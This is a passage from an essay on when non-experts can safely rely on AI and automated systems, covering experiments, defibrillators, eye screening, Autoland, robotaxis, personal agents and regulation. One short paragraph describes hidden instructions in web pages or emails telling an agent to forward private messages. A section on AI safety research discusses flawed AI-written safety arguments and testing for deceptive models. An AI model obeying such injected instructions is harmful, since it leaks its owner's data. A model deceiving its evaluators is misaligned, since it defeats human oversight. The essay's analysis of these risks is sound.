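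Autor and Neil Thompson added a more general account in *Expertise* (2025) of what happens to a job when machines take over part of it. If machines take the easier tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so wages rise and fewer people qualify. Wages fall and more people can do the job if machines take the harder tasks, because the remaining work needs less expertise. Computers took over tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly routine bookkeeping and moved towards problem-solving, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, and their pay fell while their numbers grew. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over about four decades.

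On this account, automation raised the expertise that Bainbridge's operators needed, because the controller did the routine work and they handled the emergencies. Crowston and Bolici describe a more recent case in telephone sales. An AI system made the first calls to find people who might want a credit card, and human agents took over to close the sale. The best agents were 2.8 times as likely as the worst to make a sale, apparently because they could answer questions they had not been trained for.

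Vibe coding doesn't fit either case neatly, because the tool writes the code but leaves the user to check the access rules, which also takes expertise. An employer who noticed this would hire someone qualified to check them. Nobody does this for Lovable's customers, so they are left to check the rules themselves, whether or not they are qualified.

### Inside and outside the tool's competence

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 management consultants on two kinds of task, and the results differed greatly between the two. Some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

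The first task was to develop and market a new product, which suited GPT-4 well. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with the model worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier assessment improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. (Other accounts of the experiment give 43% and 17%, but the pattern is the same.)

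The second task was a case about brand strategy. Spreadsheet data suggested one answer, but a clue in the interview notes pointed to another, and GPT-4 tended to miss it. Consultants without AI got the case right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received the introduction to prompts. The introduction may have made them more confident in the model without helping them see where it failed.

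Deferring to the model was sensible on the first task and a mistake on the second, although the model and the kind of consultant were the same and both tasks looked like ordinary work to the consultants. A current model would very likely find the clue, but other tasks would still be beyond it, and somebody who uses AI for unfamiliar work still can't easily tell which ones.

### Who does the checking?

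The customer support agents could benefit from the assistant even if they couldn't have evaluated a language model themselves, because other people had done much of the work of finding this boundary. Their employer chose the assistant and piloted it before giving it to thousands of people. The assistant gave no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. The company tracked how many problems each agent resolved and how satisfied customers were, and managers gave agents feedback every week.

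*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a field experiment without this support, in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. The stronger entrepreneurs did better with it, the weaker ones did worse, and the average effect was zero. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different suggestions. The weaker entrepreneurs apparently couldn't tell which suggestions would suit their business, as the paradox predicts.

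Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise needed to tell good AI output from bad. They argue that AI helps the weakest users most when someone else supplies that expertise. In a first-year economics course at a British university, a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides before students saw them. The share of exam marks below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and about three quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks.

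This fits their explanation but doesn't test it, because no students received the same materials unchecked. Extra revision materials might help weaker students most whether or not a tutor has checked them. Students may also have spent more time on the half of the course with the new materials and less on the other half, which would exaggerate the benefit.

Experience helps more when the remaining task is to check the tool's output. Crowston and Bolici cite a study of people who assign billing codes to medical records. An AI system suggested the codes, and the staff accepted or rejected them. Everyone got faster, but the experienced staff gained more because they could tell more quickly whether a code was right. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent also found that the more expertise a user showed, the more the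 agent got done per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. The analysis wasn't an experiment, though, and experts may have chosen more suitable tasks.

The expertise that matters may sometimes be skill at working with AI rather than knowledge of the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) attributes differences in what people gain from AI to this skill, which includes setting clear objectives and interpreting uncertain answers. In its experiment, some training and guidance narrowed the differences without lowering average performance. If this is right, some of the help novices need would be fairly cheap to provide.

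### People who choose their own tasks

Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these studies give everyone the same task, while people in real life do different work. This matters for the paradox because a tool can lead novices to take on tasks they would otherwise have left alone. A weak support agent with an AI assistant answers the same questions as before, but a restaurant owner with an app builder starts keeping a database of customers' phone numbers. An experiment that fixes the task can't detect harm from choosing a harder one.

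The "least skilled" people in most of these studies were also trained for the job. Even the worst consultant had passed Boston Consulting Group's hiring process, and the junior trainees in the ear study had medical degrees. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 employees at IG Group, a trading company, in which people used AI to do work outside their own jobs. AI made the unfamiliar work easier to attempt but didn't bring novices up to the level of experts.

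Complete outsiders can do well when they can see whether the result is right. In a 2022 experiment described by Crowston and Bolici, 50 people who couldn't program used GPT-3 to recreate a web page, and 95% of them finished, in about the same time as professional programmers. They could check their page by looking at it next to the original. The members of the public who asked chatbots about medical symptoms had nothing similar to compare the answers with, and did badly.

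### Average gains and rare disasters

Most of the studies that found benefits for novices report averages, which count every error as equally bad. The ear doctors' 384 corrections outweigh their 46 lost diagnoses unless each lost diagnosis did more than about eight times as much harm as each correction did good, which seems unlikely for eardrums. An imbalance that large is quite possible for an app builder, because one leak of a thousand passports may do more harm than a thousand slightly better booking pages do good.

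Small studies can also easily miss rare failures. If the stroke model made a disastrous recommendation once per thousand patients, there would be only about a 15% chance of seeing one among 161 cases. A doctor who deferred to the model would then be right more often than before, but could still follow a disastrous recommendation of a kind that the study would probably have missed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied three million chats, enough to catch rare failures if someone records them. But they measured speed, whether the agent resolved the problem, and how satisfied the customer was. Payroll and tax were among the most common subjects. A business owner who got a quick, friendly but wrong answer about payroll tax might have rated the agent highly and not discovered the error until the tax bill arrived.

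## When can automation do without an expert user?

The support agents who gained most from AI had an employer that chose the tool and measured the results. The clearest exceptions to the automation paradox are automatic systems that serve people with no relevant training or supervision. Few people would now restrict these systems to experts.

### Defibrillators for anyone

In ventricular fibrillation, a common cause of sudden cardiac arrest, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. Deciding whether to give the shock used to require someone who could read a heart trace. The automated defibrillators in airports and schools analyze the rhythm through two sticky pads, give spoken instructions, and allow a shock only if they detect a rhythm it could correct.

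In *Comparison of naive sixth-grade children with trained professionals* (1999), Gundry and colleagues had 15 schoolchildren use an automated external defibrillator in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, while paramedics and ambulance technicians took 67. CBS News reported that the children were given brief instructions on how to remove the pads and where to put them. A small simulation can't reproduce the panic of a real emergency, but waiting for an ambulance usually delays the shock by far more than the children's extra 23 seconds.

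Experts can overestimate how much expertise a tool requires. *A qualitative study to identify barriers to deployment and student training* reports that medical experts once urged caution about letting the public use defibrillators, and that the American Heart Association did not clearly acknowledge until 2000 that the devices were safe for lay rescuers. In later simulations, even children of six or seven delivered a shock quickly after minimal training.

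Some knowledge still helps. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) reports that 236 new medical students performed better after brief instruction than before it. The device also leaves one setup task to the rescuer, who must switch it to a paediatric mode for smaller children. Someone who has never heard of this mode could easily miss it. *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode* (Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues, 2022) compares three devices on which the rescuer activates the mode by changing the electrodes, inserting a key or pressing a button.

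A bystander using an automated defibrillator can do little harm, because a person in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without treatment and the device won't shock someone who has only fainted.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. It was then the only AI system in medicine authorised to work that way.

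Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours' training. Among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could fully analyse, the system caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but an outside reading centre supplied the diagnoses used to check its results.

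The software checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough, and tells the operator when to retake them or use drops to widen the pupil. It gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients whom the reading centre had graded. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so clearing them all would have been a mistake.

A wrong result usually does limited harm. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unneeded appointment rather than an unnecessary treatment. Patients the system misses should have another screening a year later.

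The main risk for an untrained user is misunderstanding a negative result. A patient may take it to mean that their eyes are healthy, but the system looks only for diabetic eye disease. It did not flag 6 of 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of blindness.

The fallback also works only if patients use it. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomised trial in which every young person offered AI screening during a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral. Of those with abnormal results, 64% then saw an eye specialist, which is far better than before but still leaves more than a third without the expert they needed.

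Other products for the same task can be much worse at detecting images that are too poor to judge. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a field test at an Indian health centre, human graders found the images of 50 eyes unusable, but the AI system identified only 4 of them. It also found only about a quarter of the cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision. A clinic without an eye doctor would have struggled to tell this product from a good one, so somebody with expertise has to choose the tool. One useful sign is whether the maker accepts liability for mistakes. The maker of IDx-DR does so by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional".

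### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system that takes over a light aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. It starts by itself or when anyone on board, including a passenger, presses a button. It then chooses an airport based on weather, terrain and runway, tells air traffic controllers what is happening, and lands. On Flight 447, by contrast, the pilots had to take over from the automation.

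More than 2,500 aircraft across more than 15 models had Autoland by October 2026, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded use in a real emergency.

In December 2025, a Beechcraft Super King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, report that it was carrying two pilots and no passengers. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland started automatically, and they decided to leave it on because the situation was complex. Autoland sent controllers a false message that the pilot was incapacitated, then landed the plane safely near Denver.

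The landing is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that passengers could rely on Autoland without a pilot. Two qualified people were watching and ready to take back control, as with any other autopilot. Even a system that failed one time in three would have had a two-thirds chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The case for Autoland therefore rests mostly on its testing and on the fact that a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot has very little chance of landing without it. Garmin says Autoland won't work if the aircraft has mechanical trouble, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls.

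### Taxis with an empty driver's seat

A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi doesn't have to watch the road or know how to drive. Driver assistance looks similar from outside, but the customer has to handle every failure.

Driverless taxis have the best safety evidence of these systems. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in four cities. The robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the robotaxis had a slightly higher crash rate, based on a small sample. Waymo's own figures cover more than 270 million miles and show even better safety results.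 Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the company keeps changing its software, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

Waymo's employees and contractors do much of the work that its passengers no longer have to do. In ambiguous situations, a car can request advice from a remote agent. About 70 agents were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They don't steer, and only a team in the United States can move a stopped car. Waymo and its competitors say their cars would reject dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Markey, which investigated the industry, says a federal inquiry into a Waymo incident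 casts doubt on this.

A car can signal for help only if it detects that something is wrong. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". He could see the mistake but had no way to drive the car.

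Waymo owned all 3,871 affected cars and updated their software within two weeks. The update didn't fully work, and three cars entered another closure on 5 November. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, though nobody had been hurt in the latest incidents, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Passengers didn't need to understand any of this to be protected, because the operator and the regulator could act for all of them at once.

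### Where the expertise went

| System | What the user does | What happens if the system can't cope | Who does the expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Attaches pads, follows instructions | No shock | Maker, then the ambulance crew |
| Eye screening | Takes photographs | No result, so the patient can see a specialist | Maker and eye specialists |
| Autoland | Presses a button, or nothing | A pilot must fly, if one is able to | Garmin and air traffic control |
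| Robotaxi | Gets in | The car can stop or ask for advice | Waymo |

All four systems have a fairly narrow task. A defibrillator decides whether to give a shock. Driving is much broader, but Waymo narrows it by choosing which cities and roads to serve, and it can withdraw from freeways when the cars do badly there. The makers could therefore test on something close to the job the systems would do, whereas nobody can test an app builder on every app a customer might describe.

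A system with a safe fallback can be useful before it is perfect. The eye software can return no result, and a driverless taxi can usually pull over. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Autoland makes more sense as a backup for a pilot than as a replacement.

Recognising when to use the fallback is harder. The robotaxis failed to do this in construction zones but still crashed less than human drivers overall, so a system may not need to recognise every limit if its unnoticed mistakes are rare and mild enough. But a low crash rate on city streets doesn't show that the cars are safe for people repairing a freeway.

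The last condition is that experts at the company that makes or operates the tool do the remaining tasks. Waymo, for example, doesn't ask passengers to decide whether the car has interpreted a road sign correctly. Lovable also employs experts, and an improvement to its security scan can protect many customers, but it leaves each customer to decide whether their own access rules are right.

These four examples are mostly successes, so they can't prove that the conditions are sufficient. The Indian eye test had a narrow task and specialists to fall back on, but the software still failed to recognise bad images.

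### Tests that somebody else wrote

App builders can't easily meet those conditions, but software might still check a program for a user who can't. The simplest method is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A *specification* states what a program, proof or system is supposed to do, and every test contains a small piece of one. For example, "a visitor who hasn't logged in gets no customer records" is a specification that a computer can test in a second.

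An expert has to think of that test, but only once. It can then protect thousands of people who have never heard of access rules. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) applies this idea to publishing software. The tool inspects a package before release and blocks it if it contains things such as private keys, passwords or files that reveal the source code. Each warning explains how to fix the problem, because a vibe coder may not know what the relevant settings file is.

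Xie's main example shows why even experts need such checks. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, that exposed about 512,000 lines of the company's code because the packaging rules failed to leave out one file. The program worked, so testing its functions wouldn't have revealed the problem. Xie argues that AI coding tools are good at adding what people ask for but rarely check that something is absent, and that users rarely think to ask them to.

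The scanner VibeGuard caught every type of planted fault in eight artificial projects, raised two false alarms, and passed the one clean project. Xie designed both the scanner and the projects, and says real programs will contain subtler faults. The result shows that software can enforce known rules without an expert user, but it doesn't show that software can find every fault.

Passing many tests also provides less assurance than it seems. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 90% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a user needs about 3,000 tests that resemble real use, with no failures. Random tests are a poor guide to security because an attacker looks for the one input that fails.

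### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system can look for faults that nobody wrote a test for, and it doesn't need a complete specification. It can guess, for example, that a list of customers shouldn't be public. But it guarantees nothing, and it is less useful if it misses the same faults as the first system.

If a tool makes errors in 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches 80% of them, two errors per hundred tasks get through. A second reviewer that also catches 80%, independently of the first, would reduce the number to 0.4. But if no current model detects a tenth of the tool's errors, at least one error per hundred tasks will get through however many models the user adds as reviewers. In the audit of vibe-coded applications, asking the agent to review its own changes barely reduced the number of vulnerabilities.

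AI systems are now very reliable on many tasks, though less consistent than a single good answer suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best got 96% to 98% right on one try. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, those five averaged 86%. A user who sees an AI reviewer catch a fault once can't assume it will catch the same fault in a slightly different app.

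Error rates on everyday questions are probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for a system reading scans than for one reading code.

The user also has to decide what to do about the reviewer's warnings. A warning that a table lacks a row-level security policy is useless to most restaurant owners, and they may dismiss it. A good reviewer could instead present the question, "Should strangers be able to see your customers' phone numbers?" The owner can answer that better than anyone, without training. This is probably the most promising way for software to help novices, because much of a specification concerns what the user wants, but it helps only with issues the reviewer raises.

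### Proofs that a computer has checked

A machine-checked proof offers the strongest guarantee. Mathematicians and programmers can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or how long it is. If the checker accepts the proof, the statement follows from the assumptions, barring a bug in the checker. A novice can therefore accept a proof from an AI system without trusting that system.

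A proof checker doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the right one. For example, an app's owner might have a valid proof that nobody can read customer records without logging in. But if anyone can create an account, a stranger could still log in and read every record. The owner needed to prove that each customer can read only their own records. Someone has to notice the difference and make sure the proof's assumptions match the database the app uses.

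Even experts have to do this work after a proof is finished. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. This encryption relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers developed it to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

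The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponentially. A bank that wants to know whether its encryption is still safe needs someone to work out whether the theorem applies to the particular lattices in that encryption, and what a growth rate implies for keys of a particular length.

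In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards, but expected the attack to improve. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. Three days after Anthropic published the papers, NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

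The computer check was still valuable because a flaw in the proofs was no longer a serious worry, and the panel could concentrate on what the proofs meant. The bank also didn't need its own cryptographer, since it could read the panel's advice. But this case had enormous public interest, and an ordinary business that asks an AI system to prove its app secure won't get a panel to interpret the theorem.

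### Agents that use your accounts

OpenAI's Dots are personal AI agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They can do this without being asked. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

Defibrillators and robotaxis mostly meet the conditions for doing without an expert user, but Dots fit them poorly. The first condition is a narrow task, whereas an agent connected to someone's email, calendar and bank card can do much of what its owner can do online. OpenAI can test it on common jobs, but not on every combination of accounts and wishes.

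Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has about a 54% chance of finishing 20 steps without an error. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, but the user may miss the rest.

An agent's natural fallback is to ask the user. This works well for questions about the user's own preferences, where the user is already the expert. A lot of personal work is like this, since most people can tell whether an email sounds like them or whether they want an aisle seat. Asking works badly for questions that take expertise, such as whether to give another service full access to a mailbox or accept a contract's cancellation terms. Asking too often is also risky, because people who approve 50 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

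A web page or email can contain hidden instructions intended for an AI agent, such as an order to forward private messages. If the agent follows them, the agent and its owner may both fail to notice that anything went wrong.

OpenAI still does some of the expert work, since it can watch for patterns of failure and update every agent at once, much as Waymo updates its cars. But OpenAI can't easily tell that an agent bought a sofa the user didn't want, or ended a friendship with a polite email, whereas Waymo can usually tell when one of its cars has hit something.

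When the conditions for doing without an expert are missing, users can create some of them by limiting what an agent can do. They can let it draft emails but not send them, give it a card with a $50 limit, and restrict it to bookings they can cancel. These limits take no technical knowledge, and they make the worst outcome tolerable even if the user never learns to judge the agent's work. The limits also remove some of the convenience people are paying for, so it would help if makers turned them on by default.

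### When the AI is better than every checker

In all these cases, some human expert can still judge the system, even if the user can't. That may stop being true as AI improves. Everyone, including the companies that build the systems, would then be in the novice's position, and Bainbridge's problem of monitoring a superior machine would apply to whole fields of research.

Expert users matter most in AI safety research. Developers want AI systems to help work out whether more capable systems are safe, partly because human researchers are too slow to keep up. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a 400-page argument that a new model has no harmful goals, because its own staff couldn't write one in time. If the staff also can't find the argument's mistakes, the company may accept a flawed argument, and it has a commercial reason to accept good news. The system might also share a flaw with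 the model it is assessing.

Current AI research shows a milder version of this problem. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, found that AI systems could produce research faster than anyone could verify it. One system wrote complete papers for about $15 each, and another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Some AI-written code ran without errors but carried out the wrong algorithm. The systems did best at structured tasks with an external check, and Kong and colleagues recommended that people keep responsibility for judgement and experimental design. The lattice results, published five months later, are much more impressive than the surveyed work, but they also came from a field where a computer can check the proofs.

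The main reply to the argument is that buyers can split the research into parts that are easier to check than the whole. A computer can verify the proofs, a second team can rerun the experiments, and researchers can test predictions on data the AI system never saw. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each would look for flaws in the other's case, so the judge would only have to assess the point in dispute. The hope is that a person can recognise a flaw they could not have found themselves.

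In a large part of research, people can check an AI system's result without understanding the method behind it. For example, if a system invents a test for deceptive models and reports that it catches 95% of them, researchers can train some new models to deceive, keep them secret from the system, and see how many the test catches.

The reply is weaker about how the parts fit together. The 95% figure matters only if models that researchers trained to deceive resemble models that learned to deceive on their own, and rerunning the experiment can't establish that. Somebody also has to notice any part missing from the list, just as Lovable's customers have to notice a missing access rule. Small error rates add up here too. An argument with 20 independent steps, each 99% likely to be sound, has an 82% chance of being sound as a whole.

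Track records could help non-experts decide when to trust an automated system, as Goldman suggested for human experts. A system that has made hundreds of surprising predictions about how models behave, all of which came true, deserves some trust on a question nobody can check yet. But the most important safety predictions concern models more capable than any that exist, and a record earned on weaker models may not carry over to them. A company can also plant a known flaw in a model and see whether its AI researchers find it, though this only tests whether they can find the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

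## What do regulators and courts require of sellers and users?

When users can't check a tool's work, the law can require them to learn how, make their employer appoint someone who can, restrict the tool to professionals, or hold the seller responsible. Regulators and courts have tried all four, mostly without measuring the results.

### Training the staff

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, originally required companies that make or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". This is roughly the knowledge and skill to use AI in an informed way and to understand its risks. The EU weakened the duty in July 2026. Companies must now "support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows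 the old and new wording together. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission had first proposed removing the duty from companies.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on small ones. The duty had applied for nearly a year and a half by then, but the preamble gives no evidence on whether it had made anyone better at using AI.

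Article 4 still has some force. In *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur tells companies that they don't need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It also recommends keeping records of training, although a record that a course took place doesn't show that anyone learned to spot an error.

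The training requirement in Article 4 of the EU AI Act does little for people who work alone. It covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, so a restaurant owner with no employees has nobody to train. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. The exemption is reasonable, since no regulator could train everyone who asks a chatbot about a headache, but it leaves out many of the people with the least help.

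### Appointing an overseer

The EU AI Act requires more for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

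This is a sensible response to the paradox, because the maker has to supply the information and the employer the expert. But an ordinary app builder isn't a high-risk system, so Lovable's customers don't get the information or the expert.

Nobody knows yet how well these rules work, because the July amendments postponed their start from August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

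### Can people do the overseeing?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments have required people to oversee algorithms without checking whether they can. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that an official is free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

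Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve everything. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they do it at the right times, and they often don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode advice to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

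Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security. He would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Some of Green's evidence is open to other readings. A judge who detains someone the algorithm recommends releasing may care more about public safety, so the override isn't necessarily a mistake, though this doesn't excuse treating defendants differently by race. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that algorithms can make people's predictions more accurate even when people are bad at knowing which advice to reject. That is a reason to use the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the overseer adds anything.

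Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to be effective, overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that organisations should train overseers on cases with known errors and make sure that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers.

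The best reply to Green is that he considers only people who judge individual decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a whole system and can intervene may oversee it better than someone who approves each decision without much thought. For example, an auditor might notice that a recruitment tool rejects nearly all women over 50, even if each rejection looks reasonable alone. We can learn little from Green's evidence about how well people do this.

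The average result of past experiments is also a poor guide to how well any particular arrangement will work. Margondai and colleagues point out that results varied enormously between studies in the analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI.

None of these replies shows that ordinary organisations provide good oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways for regulators to check. They can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer attended a course and has a stop button, or run an experiment to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Airports already do something similar to the experiment when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and record whether the screeners notice. Experiments cost more than a checklist, but even the experienced radiologists who were misled by wrong AI suggestions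 in the mammogram study would have passed a checklist.

### Making filers check their citations

Courts ask users to check something much more specific. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Novices can check that an authority exists, and the requirement may alert those who didn't know to check, if they read the rule. Checking that an authority is accurately cited is harder for them if that means deciding whether a case supports their argument.

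American courts have also imposed large penalties for invented citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes several from March 2026. One court suspended a lawyer from practising in its district for three months and ordered the lawyer and the firm to pay more than $47,000 in the other side's legal fees. Another penalised both the plaintiffs and their lawyers, and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

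These penalties haven't stopped the problem. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases involving AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.4 times the 2025 total.

The rise doesn't prove that penalties have no effect, since more people were probably using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at spotting its mistakes. But people without lawyers, who account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, are unlikely to hear that an Alabama court has suspended somebody. Florida's rule could provide a better test. Researchers could check random samples of filings from before and after the change and compare the results with those from a state without such a rule.

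### Different rules for doctors and patients

American law on medical software depends partly on who will use it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
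- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third condition, so it is a device. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that such distinctions exist because a professional may be better able to recognise a doubtful answer, while a patient may rely on it more heavily. If the doctor can catch mistakes, the regulator has less need to examine the software before it goes on sale.

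The FDA also thinks that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a doctor probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice. The Flight 447 pilots faced a similar shortage of time. The FDA's examples show that small changes in a product's purpose or data can change how the agency treats it.

| Software for health professionals | Change that would make the FDA regulate it as a device |
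|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history and test results | It predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and recent hospital stays | It also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | It analyses the image itself |

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that recommends a single option. It now doesn't enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the changes to let more products go on sale without prior review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026).

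The distinction between doctors and patients is reasonable but crude. The exemption depends on whether the maker intends to let professionals review the advice, not on whether they actually do. It also treats all health professionals alike, although wrong AI estimates misled early-stage trainee radiologists far more often than advanced ones.

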